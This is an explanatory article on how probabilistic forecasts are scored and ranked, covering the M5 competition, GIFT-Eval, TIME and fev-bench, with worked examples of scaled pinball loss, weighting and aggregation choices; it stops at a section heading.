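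Intervals can also be too wide. In New Zealand's 2025 season, 98.2% of hospital admissions data for respiratory syncytial virus fell within the national programme's 95% intervals, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

A Google AI system has since produced a model that scored better than the COVID-19 hub's ensemble. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model in the system repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program and keeps the versions that score well. For hospital admissions in 2024–25, the system's model had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble. At each stage the system chose a model by its results over the preceding six weeks and then forecast the next period.

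The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, while the Hub's teams had only what hospitals had reported by each weekly deadline. Any corrections to earlier weeks would have helped only the Google model, so better data may account for part of the 10% difference. In a separate comparison covering only three forecast dates, 14 of the system's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble. Those dates supply 624 scores across 52 states and territories and four horizons, but a single national upturn or downturn can affect most of them at once.

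## The M5 competition: quantile forecasts for 42,840 Walmart sales series

Cramer and colleagues left national figures out of their averages of COVID-19 forecasts because the national series would have outweighed the states. The M5 competition faced the same problem on a larger scale because it scored all its series together, from one product in one store to everything sold in ten Walmart stores.

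M5 was the fifth forecasting competition in a series founded by Spyros Makridakis, and it ran on the website Kaggle from March to June 2020. The Accuracy track asked for point forecasts. The other track, described in *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021), asked for nine quantiles of daily unit sales: the median and both ends of the 50% (levels 0.25 and 0.75), 67% (0.165 and 0.835), 95% (0.025 and 0.975) and 99% (0.005 and 0.995) intervals. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) reports 892 teams. De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), whose team came sixth, report 909 in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*.

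The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, giving 30,490 series at the lowest level. The organisers summed these in eleven ways, such as by product across all stores, by department within each store, by state, and into a single total. The twelve levels together have 42,840 series, with only 154 in the top nine. Teams had 1,941 days of history, up to 22 May 2016, and forecast the next 28 days from that single origin. With nine quantiles per series per day, a full set of forecasts contained about 10.8 million numbers.

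### Dividing each loss by the series' own past

To put all the series on one scale, the organisers divided each series' pinball loss by its typical day-to-day change:

scaled pinball loss = (average pinball loss over the 28 test days) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the series' past)

The denominator is the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) explains that the average starts at the first day with a sale so that the zeros before a product's launch don't count. This score is also called the scaled quantile loss (SQL).

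Suppose a store sold 8, 10, 9, 11 and 10 bars of soap on five days, and total sales across all products and stores were 5,000 times as large each day. The soap's sales changed by 2, 1, 2 and 1 from one day to the next, or 1.5 on average.

| | Soap in one store | All products and stores |
|---|---|---|
| Average day-to-day change | 1.5 | 7,500 |
| Forecast of the 0.75 quantile | 11 | 55,000 |
| Actual sales | 13 | 65,000 |
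| Pinball loss | 1.5 | 7,500 |
| Scaled pinball loss | 1 | 1 |

The two forecasts are equally wrong relative to their series, so their scaled losses are the same. In a plain average of the two pinball losses, the soap would contribute very little, just as small states contribute very little to an average WIS.

Scaling adjusts for the size of each series but not for how hard it is to forecast. If sales are independent normal noise around a constant level, a forecaster who knows the true distribution has an expected scaled loss of 0.165, averaged over M5's nine levels and 28 days. If sales follow a random walk with normal steps, the same forecaster's expected loss is 0.84, because uncertainty grows over the 28 days while the denominator measures only one-day changes. A weekly pattern, such as busy Saturdays, lowers the loss for a forecaster who knows about it, because it makes the day-to-day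 changes in the denominator larger.

For point forecasts, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error over the test period by the same denominator. A point forecast of 10 bars on the day the store sold 13 has a scaled error of 3/1.5 = 2. If a team submits one number for all nine quantiles, its scaled pinball loss, averaged over those quantiles, is exactly half its MASE. A MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean the forecast is bad, because it compares the errors of forecasts up to 28 days ahead with the errors of naive forecasts one day ahead.

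### When the past hardly changes

The denominator is tiny when a product's past sales are nearly constant. Suppose that a product sold one unit on its first day, one more a year later and nothing else in 1,001 days. Its sales changed by one unit three times in 1,000 steps, so the denominator is 0.003. A team sensibly forecasts zero at all nine levels, and then a customer buys five units on one of the 28 test days. The average pinball loss is only 0.5 × 5/28, or 0.089, but the scaled loss is 29.8. If 99 other series each score 0.26, this one product accounts for more than half of their combined score. If the product had sold exactly two units every day since its launch, the denominator would be zero and the score undefined.

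M5's weights gave it some protection. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, give the weight of series i as

wᵢ = (1/12) × (dollar sales of series i) / (total dollar sales)

where both sales figures cover the last 28 days before the test. A product that sold nothing in those four weeks has no weight, however badly its score explodes. Anyone who reuses the scaled loss with equal weights loses this protection. Some benchmarks, GIFT-Eval among them, divide by the outcomes instead of the past.

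The choice of denominator may matter less than these examples suggest. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, compared two models on the 30,490 product-store series with three denominators: the average day-to-day change, average past sales, and the loss the series' own historical quantiles would have had on past data. The same model scored better every time, whichever denominator they used. They still recommend checking a result with at least two denominators.

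The factor of 1/12 in the weights gives every aggregation level the same total weight. Lowering the scaled loss of the single national series by 0.01 therefore improved a team's final score as much as lowering it by 0.01 for each of the 30,490 product-store series. The 154 series at the top nine levels had 75% of the weight. At the awards event, Chris Fry of Google pointed out that 90% of the weight lay on 11% of the series (Rahul, 2020, *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony*). Fry objected that teams could win by concentrating on those series, while a retailer also has to stock the products in the others and throw away what doesn't sell.

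### Who won, and where the gains came from

The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, had a weighted scaled pinball loss of 0.154. The runner-up had 0.159, and de Rezende and colleagues had 0.162. The organisers' best benchmark was ARIMA, a classical statistical method that forecasts a series from its recent values and errors. Its loss was about 0.205, so the winner's was 25% lower. The seasonal naive forecast had a loss of about 0.256, and the winner's was 40% lower.

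*Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) examines performance separately by aggregation level and by quantile. The sixth-placed team's results show how much performance depends on aggregation level.

| Series | Number | Scaled loss of sixth-placed team | Reduction against seasonal naive | Reduction against ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.081 | 56% | 49% |
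| Each store | 10 | 0.119 | 45% | 27% |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.175 | 33% | 13% |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 0.304 | 16% | 6% |
| Product in a state | 9,147 | 0.274 | 21% | 8% |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.264 | 27% | 13% |

This team's 13% was the largest improvement on ARIMA for single products in single stores, the level at which shops place their orders. Most of the variation in one product's sales at one store is noise. Adding up thousands of products cancels much of that noise and leaves weekly and holiday patterns that a good model can learn.

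Gains also differed by quantile. Makridakis said at the awards event that they were largest in the middle of the distribution and marginal or negative in the tails. The sixth-placed team's results only partly match this. Its loss was lower than ARIMA's by 5% at level 0.005, 28% at 0.165, 22% at the median and 23% at 0.995. The four outermost quantiles made up only 11% of this team's total loss, so the tails had little effect on the ranking.

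Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objects to the organisers' benchmarks because they assumed normally distributed errors, which can produce negative quantiles and make no sense for a product that sells zero, one or two units a day. He tested benchmarks designed for counts. The best was one of the simplest, which used the product's historical quantiles for each day of the week. At the product-store level it scored 0.310, competitive with many of the top 50 teams, though ARIMA scored slightly better at about 0.303. Kolassa's benchmarks did poorly at higher aggregation levels. His objection is fair, but it doesn't cancel out the winners' gains.

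He also doubts that gains of this size save a shop much money. If a store sells three units a week, a forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the store can only order packs of eight, it will order one pack either way. Of 929 products at a European retailer he worked with, only 168 could be ordered singly, and 381 came in cartons of twelve.

### What one 28-day period can establish

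A 25% lead over ARIMA is hard to attribute to luck, but the winner's 3% lead over the runner-up could be luck because all 42,840 series were scored on the same 28 days. If a hot weekend or a delayed delivery makes a team's forecast wrong for one series, it probably does the same for many others, and the aggregated series are sums of the same sales. The results therefore provide much less evidence than 42,840 independent series would.

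Hewamalage and colleagues tested how stable the rankings were in the Accuracy track, which used the same series, weights and dates. They ranked the top 50 teams on the first 14 days and again on the last 14. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so a team's rank in the first fortnight was not a useful predictor of its rank in the second.

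This overstates the problem somewhat. The last 14 days are the longer horizons, at which different methods may do well. The 50 teams were also the best of a very large field, so their scores were similar, and small differences are easily reversed. But the weights are also partly responsible. On product-store series alone, the correlation between the two fortnights was 0.74. Hewamalage and colleagues also split the products at random into two halves and ranked the teams on each over the full 28 days. The correlation was 0.56 for the top 50 and only 0.29 for the top five. With equal weights for all series it was at least 0.96, but the national total then counted no more than a single product in one store. They conclude that broad findings, such as the strength of methods based on decision trees, probably hold, but that fine distinctions between teams do not.

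Fry also objected to the single window and said that Google evaluates its forecasts over about a year to cover all the holidays. M5's test ran from 23 May to 19 June 2016, so it did not measure who would have forecast Christmas sales best.

The contest's incentives make the order at the top even less reliable. Kolassa notes that a team gains little by finishing 20th instead of 50th but a lot by reaching the top ten, which gives teams a reason to submit riskier forecasts. A proper score doesn't remove this incentive, because the teams were competing for rank rather than for the best expected score. In the Accuracy track, the second- and fifth-placed teams multiplied their forecasts by a constant. A constant that happens to match that month's growth can improve almost any method's accuracy at the level of total sales.

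A hidden test set also protects an evaluation only until the outcomes are published. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting* presents a method that would have placed 11th, but it was developed six years after the competition, when the outcomes were already public.

Twenty-eight days is an especially short period for evaluating extreme quantiles. Even with a correct forecast, there is an 87% chance that sales never exceed the 0.995 quantile in that time. A quantile set somewhat too low will then usually have the lower loss, as with the too-narrow forecast of electricity demand on ordinary days. The correct forecast's advantage comes from the few series where sales do exceed the quantile.

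Corani and colleagues showed how this affects rankings by drawing 100,000 test sets of 28 values from a standard normal distribution and comparing the true distribution with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. At level 0.99, the true distribution had the lower average loss over all test sets, but it lost 58% of the individual comparisons. Win rate (the share of comparisons in which a model has the lower error) and average rank would therefore both have picked the wrong model. Adding more series would not have helped, but using longer ones would have. With 100 values per test set, the true distribution won 63% of the comparisons. On the CRPS, it won most comparisons at every length they tried.

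The same effect may help to explain a result in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025), which ranked the 50 published M5 submissions task by task. The CRPS favoured forecasters with low variance, whereas the logarithmic score favoured those with high variance. De Rezende and colleagues came sixth by weighted loss but third by average rank.

### Products that sell nothing on most days

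According to de Rezende and colleagues, 73% of the product-store series were intermittent, with many days of zero sales. If a product sells nothing on 70% of days, every correct quantile up to level 0.7 is zero, including those at five of M5's nine levels. Models that capture the product's low sales rate will all forecast zero at those five levels and get the same loss there.

Suppose the product sells nothing on 70% of days, one unit on 15%, two on 10% and five on 5%, whatever the day of the week. Average sales are 0.6 a day. One forecaster knows this distribution, and another uses a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, with the same average.

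| Level | Correct quantile | Poisson quantile | Expected loss, correct | Expected loss, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.5 (five levels) | 0 | 0 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.835 | 1 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 0.975 | 5 | 2 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Sum | | | 1.465 | 1.630 |

The Poisson forecast gives a 45% chance of a sale on any given day, when the true chance is 30%, and almost no chance of a five-unit sale. Yet its quantiles match the correct forecast's at seven of the nine levels, which account for 91% of the correct forecast's expected loss. The two forecasts' losses therefore differ only at the top two levels. There is a 24% chance that nobody buys five units on any of the 28 test days, in which case the Poisson forecast has the lower loss.

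The Poisson distribution fails here because its variance always equals its mean, while the variance of these sales is 2.4 times the mean. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, found that nearly all the product-store series were overdispersed, meaning their variance exceeded their mean, and criticised the competition's most popular methods for neglecting this. Most teams used software for boosted decision trees, which usually fits only the mean of a distribution. Many chose a Poisson objective. Some chose the Tweedie distribution, which allows a larger variance, but the software applies a single dispersion setting to every product, store and date. Ziel recommends modelling the spread as well as the mean.

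His own results suggest that the neglect barely worsened M5 scores. He fitted simple linear models to all the product-store series with seven different distributions. With the Poisson distribution, average pinball loss was 8.1% lower than ARIMA's. With the negative binomial, which has a separate parameter for the spread, it was 8.4% lower. Choosing the best-fitting distribution for each group of products increased the reduction to 10.5%, close to the 12% or so that he reports for the best competition entries. Two other distributions that also have a second parameter did worse than ARIMA.

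Ziel is right about the forecasts, but the loss of accuracy is concentrated in the upper quantiles, and averaging over nine levels mostly hides it. Corani and colleagues compared the same two distributions at each level on the M5 data. The Poisson had the lower average scaled loss at levels 0.75 and 0.835, and the negative binomial had the lower loss at 0.975 and 0.995. By average rank, the Poisson was still better at 0.995 after all 28 days. A shop that wants to run out of stock on no more than one day in forty needs the 0.975 quantile, so it should compare models by average loss at that level. De Rezende and colleagues, who had the best score for single products in single stores, used a negative binomial distribution with a separate spread for each series.

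MASE is a poor guide to point forecasts when a series has many zeros. In the example above, always forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 0.6, while forecasting the true mean of 0.6 gives an error of 0.84. An analyst who chose models by MASE would pick the zero forecast, and stocking to it would leave the shelf empty. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) cites a large set of air force data on which always forecasting zero beat exponential smoothing, a standard method that averages past demand with more weight on recent periods. The M5 Accuracy track used squared errors, which are lowest in expectation when the forecast is the mean.

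The same problem affects time series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested whether point forecasts from twelve such models could identify the days on which a product would sell at all. The models had to rank the days in a 64-day window, with a score of 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On M5 data, a simple reference based on each product's own past, such as its sales pattern by weekday, scored 0.043. The best foundation model scored 0.013 higher, and the median model scored 0.005 lower.

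Seven of the twelve models give the median as their point forecast, and the median is zero whether the chance of a sale is 1% or 49%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other five models, most of which forecast a mean, did no better. For most of the seven, averaging the predicted quantiles instead of taking the median improved the ranking, so the models' other outputs held some of the missing information. Schoess and von Wangenheim also trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of six models to predict sale days. The best classifier scored 0.033 above the reference on M5, which is still far from a perfect ranking. The test left out windows with no sales, so it did not measure whether the models can detect when a product has stopped selling.

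## GIFT-Eval: reducing 97 forecasting tasks to one score

M5 tested forecasting methods on one retailer's sales. That is too narrow a test for a time series foundation model, which developers offer for almost any series, from hospital admissions to server loads, without further training. A model that forecasts sales well may forecast wind power poorly. Developers therefore test these models on many datasets, and then have to combine results that differ in units, frequency and difficulty.

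*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), developed at the software company Salesforce, has become the standard benchmark for these models. It contains 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven domains, including energy, transport, healthcare and sales. The time between observations ranges from ten seconds to a year. Some datasets appear at several frequencies, which makes 55 combinations of dataset and frequency. All 55 have a short horizon, and 21 also have a medium and a long horizon, which are 10 and 15 times the short one, for a total of 97 tasks.

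GIFT-Eval tests forecasts on the last tenth of each dataset, using windows that do not overlap. With hourly data, the three horizons are typically 2, 20 and 30 days. A year of hourly data leaves 876 hours for testing, enough for about 18 short windows but only one or two long ones. Results at the long horizon can therefore depend on very few dates, as they did in M5.

### From one forecast to the final score

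Suppose a model forecasts a factory's electricity use during one hour, with quantiles of 82, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104, 108, 112 and 118 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at levels 0.1 to 0.9. If the factory then uses 110 kWh, the nine pinball losses average 3.27 kWh. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on two new foundation models, describes how GIFT-Eval combines such losses into one score.

1. Double the pinball losses. The average for this forecast becomes 6.53.
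2. Add up the doubled losses for all series, windows and steps in the task, and divide by the total size of the outcomes. This forecast adds 6.53 to the first total and 110 to the second. The result for the whole task might be 0.06.
3. Divide by the seasonal naive forecast's result on the same task. If that is 0.10, the ratio is 0.6.
4. Take the geometric mean of the 97 ratios, which means multiplying them and taking the 97th root.

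The result of the second step is the weighted quantile loss, or WQL:

WQL = average over the nine levels of [2 × total pinball loss at that level / total of |y|]

The metric that GIFT-Eval reports as CRPS is an approximation computed from nine quantile levels and divided by the size of the outcomes. Each task has little effect on the final score, so a model that lowers its loss on one task by 10% lowers its final score by about 0.1%.

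The 2024 paper used the arithmetic mean of the ratios instead, along with each model's average rank. For point forecasts it used the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome and so becomes very large when an outcome is close to zero. One model's percentage error on energy data averaged nine billion times that of the seasonal naive forecast. The code history in Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* repository shows that the leaderboard switched to MASE and the geometric mean in late 2024, so its scores are not comparable with those in the paper. Salesforce added a ranking by MASE and a flag for leaked test data in August 2025, according to the update log of its *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard*.

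### Dividing by the outcomes or by past variation

Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-Eval* instructs contestants to pool the losses of all series in a task, so the largest series have the most influence. The scaled quantile loss from M5 instead divides each series' loss by that series' past variation before averaging. The two methods can rank models differently.

Suppose a task covers the hourly electricity use of a house (about 1 kWh) and a factory (about 1,000 kWh). Past changes in use were typically 0.4 kWh for the house and 200 kWh for the factory. Model A's loss is half of model B's on the house and 2% higher on the factory.

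| | Loss on the house | Loss on the factory | Weighted quantile loss | Scaled quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 102 | 0.1020 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 100 | 0.1001 | 0.50 |

B has the lower weighted loss because the house hardly affects it, and A has the lower scaled loss because that measure counts both customers equally. B is the better choice for an energy supplier that buys power for both, while A is better for a company that gives each customer a separate forecast.

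Adding a constant to a series also changes the weighted quantile loss. It does not change the scaled loss, because the differences between successive values stay the same. If temperature forecasts have an average doubled loss of 1 degree and temperatures average 10 °C, the weighted quantile loss is 0.10. In kelvins, the average temperature is 283 and the same forecasts have a weighted quantile loss of 0.0035. Comparing weighted quantile losses on two datasets therefore does not show which dataset a model forecasts better.

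GIFT-Eval's final score avoids this problem. The model and the seasonal naive forecast face the same outcomes, so the total of |y| cancels when the third step divides one WQL by the other:

ratio = total pinball loss of the model / total pinball loss of the seasonal naive

Converting temperatures to kelvins leaves this ratio unchanged, but the influence of large series remains.

### A weak baseline makes every model look good

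The ratio also depends on how well the seasonal naive forecast suits the data. If monthly sales grow by 2% a month, the value from the same month last year is 21% too low, while last month's value is 2% too low. A model that repeats last month's value would have less than a tenth of the seasonal naive's error when forecasting one month ahead.

A second baseline, ARIMA, gives a better idea of the gains. The table shows average ratios from the 2024 paper for ARIMA and for the largest version of Moirai, Salesforce's foundation model. Aksu and colleagues trained this version on a separate collection of about 230 billion data points that excluded the test data.

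| Domain | Moirai-Large | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Sales | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Economics and finance | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Healthcare | 0.69 | 0.63 |

On sales data, Moirai's average ratio was 59% below the seasonal naive's but only 16% below ARIMA's. On healthcare data, ARIMA did better than Moirai. Even the comparison with ARIMA may favor Moirai, because Aksu and colleagues gave ARIMA at most the last 1,000 values of each series and used the seasonal naive's results for any dataset that ARIMA had not finished within a day.

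### Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and rank

The choice of average can change which model ranks first. Suppose a reference model has a ratio of 1 on each of three tasks, and two other models have the following ratios.

| | Ratios | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Tasks won against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Model A | 0.5, 0.9, 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 2 of 3 |
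| Model B | 0.95, 0.95, 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 2 of 3 |

A is worse than the reference by arithmetic mean but better by geometric mean. B is slightly better than the reference on two of the three tasks but much worse on the third, so it is worse by both means.

With the arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline can also change which model looks better. With the reference as the baseline, A's mean ratio is 1.13, so A looks worse. With A as the baseline, the reference's ratios are 2, 1.11 and 0.5, which average 1.20, so the reference looks worse. The geometric mean favors A with either baseline. With a geometric mean, a weak baseline exaggerates every model's gain by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

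Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the newer TIME benchmark, prefer the geometric mean because it treats doubling and halving an error symmetrically and is less sensitive to outliers. In the 2024 results, the classical method AutoETS had an average ratio of 4.3 × 10²³ on the 32 energy tasks. If a single task caused this, its ratio was about 10²⁵. A ratio of that size would raise the geometric mean over all 97 tasks by about 80%, which is a heavy penalty but leaves the score usable.

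The geometric mean lets a halved error on one task cancel a doubled error on another, but a grid operator may lose far more from doubled errors in one region than it gains from halved errors in another. The mean is also sensitive to near-perfect results. Cutting one task's ratio from 1 to 0.01 lowers the final score by 4.6%, as much as cutting every task's ratio by 4.6%.

Ranks limit the effect of any one task, since a model can do no worse than last place on it. Counting only first places, though, would reward erratic models. Crossformer, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, was the best of 21 models on 16 tasks in 2024, more than any other model. But its average ratio on economic and financial data was 127, and its average rank over all tasks was about 14. PatchTST, another such network, was best on only ten tasks but had the best average rank.

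Average ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose X beats Y on two tasks out of three, so their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Y's developers then add two smaller versions of Y, which finish behind both models on the two tasks X won and between Y and X on the third. X's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while Y's average is still 1.67. Y now leads, although neither model's forecasts have changed. Developers often submit one model in several sizes, so this can happen in practice.

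### Why blends top the leaderboard

The pinball loss rewards combining models. For a given outcome, its graph against the forecast is a V with unequal sides. A straight line between two points on this V never runs below it. The loss is therefore convex, which means that for two forecasts a and b

loss of (a + b)/2 ≤ (loss of a + loss of b)/2

Suppose two models forecast the 0.9 quantile as 90 and 120, and the outcome is 100. Their losses are 9 and 2, which average 5.5. The average of their forecasts is 105, which has a loss of only 0.5 because the two errors partly cancel. If both forecasts are too high or both are too low, the loss of the average forecast equals the average of the two losses.

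The inequality holds for any number of models and any positive weights that sum to one, and it still holds when the losses are summed over levels, steps and series. So on every task, a blend of quantiles has a WQL no higher than the weighted average of its members' WQLs.

This guarantee does not fully extend to the final score. If one model has ratios of 0.5 and 2 on two tasks and another has 2 and 0.5, both have a geometric mean of 1. Their average ratio on each task is 1.25, so a blend could in principle score as badly as 1.25. A blend is also not guaranteed to beat its best member. But the leading models have similar scores, so a small improvement on their average is often enough to do so. If two equally good models have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their medians reduces the expected absolute error by 2.5%.

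*RacineCast-1*, a 2026 entry from Racine.ai, only combines forecasts from other models. At each quantile level, it gives a weight of 55% to Toto-2.0-FnF (itself a blend), 20% each to Toto-2.0-2.5B and TiRex-2, and 5% to Chronos-2. When added to the leaderboard of 7 July 2026, it ranked first by both WQL and MASE. *RacineCast-1-NC*, a six-member version for non-commercial use, did even better.

Racine.ai fixed the weights before testing and never fitted them to the test data. But it selected RacineCast-1 from 28 candidate blends, all of which it published. If it used their test scores to choose, RacineCast-1's score partly reflects luck. Running the blend also means running every model in it.

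Meyer and colleagues compare only single models that had not trained on GIFT-Eval data, leaving out blends, fine-tuned models and agentic systems. The table shows some of their results from September 2026, with scores on TIME where they report them.

| Model | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | TIME CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 (Google) | 0.456 | 0.667 | 0.536 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM (IBM) | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
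| t0-beta (The Forecasting Company) | 0.474 | 0.687 | 0.555 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B (Datadog) | 0.476 | 0.696 | 0.539 |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | 0.478 | 0.697 | – |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.485 | 0.698 | 0.556 |
| t0-alpha (The Forecasting Company) | 0.494 | 0.724 | 0.572 |

TimesFM-3.0 leads on all three measures, but its CRPS on GIFT-Eval is only 2.5% lower than the runner-up's. The differences further down the ranking are even smaller. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) found that a standard architecture with a good training recipe was statistically indistinguishable from Chronos-2 and two other leading models.

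### One dataset entered several times

Of the 55 combinations of dataset and frequency, 21 appear at three horizons, so they make up 63 of the 97 tasks, or 65% of the weight. A dataset that appears at several frequencies gets even more weight. The Jena weather data, a single set of 21 measurements, account for at least six tasks. Economics and finance together also account for six, although they contain 69% of the series in the benchmark.

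These weights affected the result in 2024. PatchTST had the best overall CRPS, with an average ratio of 0.56 against 0.63 for Chronos-Large. Chronos-Large did better on the short tasks, with 0.59 against 0.63, but PatchTST led overall because its ratios were lower on the medium tasks (0.52 against 0.75) and the long ones (0.44 against 0.62). Among the 17 single models in the 2026 comparison, t0-alpha ranked 12th on short tasks, ninth on medium ones and sixth on long ones.

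The benchmark sets its long horizons by multiplying the short ones, whatever the data describe, so the extra weight isn't based on how many users need long forecasts. A dataset's three tasks also test a model on many of the same dates, so they provide less evidence than three separate datasets would. Averaging within each dataset first would remove the repeated weight, but a dataset from a single weather station would still count as much as one with tens of thousands of economic series.

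### TIME: new data, grouped by pattern

Qiao and colleagues built TIME to address several of these problems. It has 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. People with knowledge of each field chose horizons to suit each application, with help from a language model. Datasets with frequent observations have three horizons, and the others have one. TIME keeps GIFT-Eval's scoring, including the seasonal naive baseline and the geometric mean.

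In the original comparison of 12 foundation models, newer versions consistently beat their predecessors. This is good evidence that developers had made progress and had not just tuned their models to familiar datasets. The absolute scores on the two benchmarks are harder to interpret. TimesFM-3.0's CRPS is 0.536 on TIME and 0.456 on GIFT-Eval, but the higher score on TIME does not prove that the model forecasts new data worse, because the seasonal naive forecast may be a stronger baseline there.

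Qiao and colleagues also group individual series by behaviour instead of industry. They split each series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and measure features such as the strength of the trend and how similar one season is to the next. For each feature, they compare models on the series above and below the median. They also separate stationary series from non-stationary ones.

The models performed similarly on weakly seasonal series but differed much more on strongly seasonal ones. In point forecast accuracy, Chronos-2 ranked first on stationary series and TimesFM-2.5 ranked first on non-stationary ones, while Toto ranked sixth on stationary series and third on non-stationary ones. A user who knows whether a series is stationary or strongly seasonal can learn more from these results than from an overall rank.

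The rankings also changed when each series, rather than each task, counted equally. Qiao and colleagues leave open which level of aggregation is best. The choice depends on whether the user wants to know how a model will do on a new dataset or on another series from a dataset like those in GIFT-Eval.

They also removed some series that looked like pure noise and replaced extreme values that they judged to be errors. This makes the comparison less erratic, but a deployed model will have to handle such series and faulty readings too. Qiao and colleagues also warn that a nearly flat forecast can score well while missing every spike. This criticism is fair if the spikes are predictable. If they aren't, smooth quantiles may be the best possible forecast, and a line with spikes in the wrong places would look more realistic without being more accurate.

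The best result on TIME now comes from a system that writes code around a foundation model. In *TIMERSI*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent adapt TimesFM 3.0 to each task, for example by adding calendar information to parking data or modelling the tides separately in ocean currents. The agent tested its changes on past windows and revised them after seeing the errors. The system's CRPS was 0.528, 1.6% lower than that of TimesFM 3.0 alone and better than all 32 earlier submissions. A version that proposed the same number of changes without learning from the errors scored 0.549, worse than TimesFM 3.0 alone.

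### Are the quantiles calibrated?

Meyer and colleagues checked coverage as well as loss. Over all forecast steps in GIFT-Eval, t0-alpha's 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%, so both were slightly too narrow. 50.0% of outcomes fell below its median, and at every quantile level they checked between 0.1 and 0.9, the share of outcomes below the forecast was within 1.4 percentage points of its target. These are averages, so errors in opposite directions on different datasets can cancel.

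They also compared t0-alpha with three other models on 12 of the tasks.

| Model | Inside the 80% interval | Below the 0.01 quantile | Below the 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 79.8% | 9.1% | 88.9% |
| t0-alpha, with added tails | 79.8% | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 74.4% | 0.9% | 98.4% |
| TiRex | 79.4% | 9.9% | 89.3% |
| Toto | 78.3% | 1.3% | 97.6% |

Chronos-2 was well calibrated at the extremes but not at level 0.1, where 15.8% of outcomes fell below its forecast. It still has a better GIFT-Eval score than t0-alpha.

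The released versions of t0-alpha and TiRex failed in the tails because they produce no quantiles below level 0.1 or above 0.9. If a user asks for the 0.99 quantile, the software returns the 0.9 quantile. Meyer and colleagues fixed most of this problem for t0-alpha without retraining it, by extending an exponential curve beyond its two outermost quantiles on each side. Over all 97 tasks, this nearly halved the loss at level 0.99, from 0.164 to 0.088.

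The improvement does not affect the leaderboard, because GIFT-Eval scores only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Across the benchmark, 10.7% of outcomes exceeded the released model's 0.99 quantile. If a bank used such a forecast as its 99% value at risk and losses exceeded it equally often, the bank would expect about 27 exceptions in 250 days. Ten are enough to put it in the red zone.

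## fev-bench: how sure a ranking of models is

Third and fourth place on GIFT-Eval are less than 0.5% apart, so changing a few datasets could have reversed their order. A leaderboard with one score per model doesn't show how likely that is. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval to comparisons between two models. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and Shchur and Ansari are also the first two authors on the paper about Chronos-2, the model that came first in their evaluation.

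### One hundred tasks

fev-bench has 100 tasks from 96 datasets in seven domains, of which energy, retail and cloud computing are the largest. In 46 tasks the model also receives covariates, extra inputs such as prices, holidays or weather. GIFT-Eval's tasks have none. Covariates can make a large difference. According to *t0*, giving t0-alpha the grid operator's forecasts of demand, wind and solar power halved its quantile loss on German electricity prices.

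Unlike GIFT-Eval, fev-bench doesn't repeat a dataset at several horizons. Each task is a rolling backtest, and the number of windows depends on the number of series: up to 20 for fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for 10 to 2,000 series, and one for more than 2,000. Liu and colleagues count 1,308 windows in total. Eight tasks have only one window, including all three that use the M5 data.

The main measure in fev-bench is the scaled quantile loss at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, with the pinball loss doubled. The loss is divided by the past error of a seasonal naive forecast, whereas M5 divided by the change from one day to the next. Averaging over windows gives one loss for each model on each task. In the original comparison, these losses formed a table with 100 rows for the tasks and 21 columns for the models.

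### Win rate and skill score

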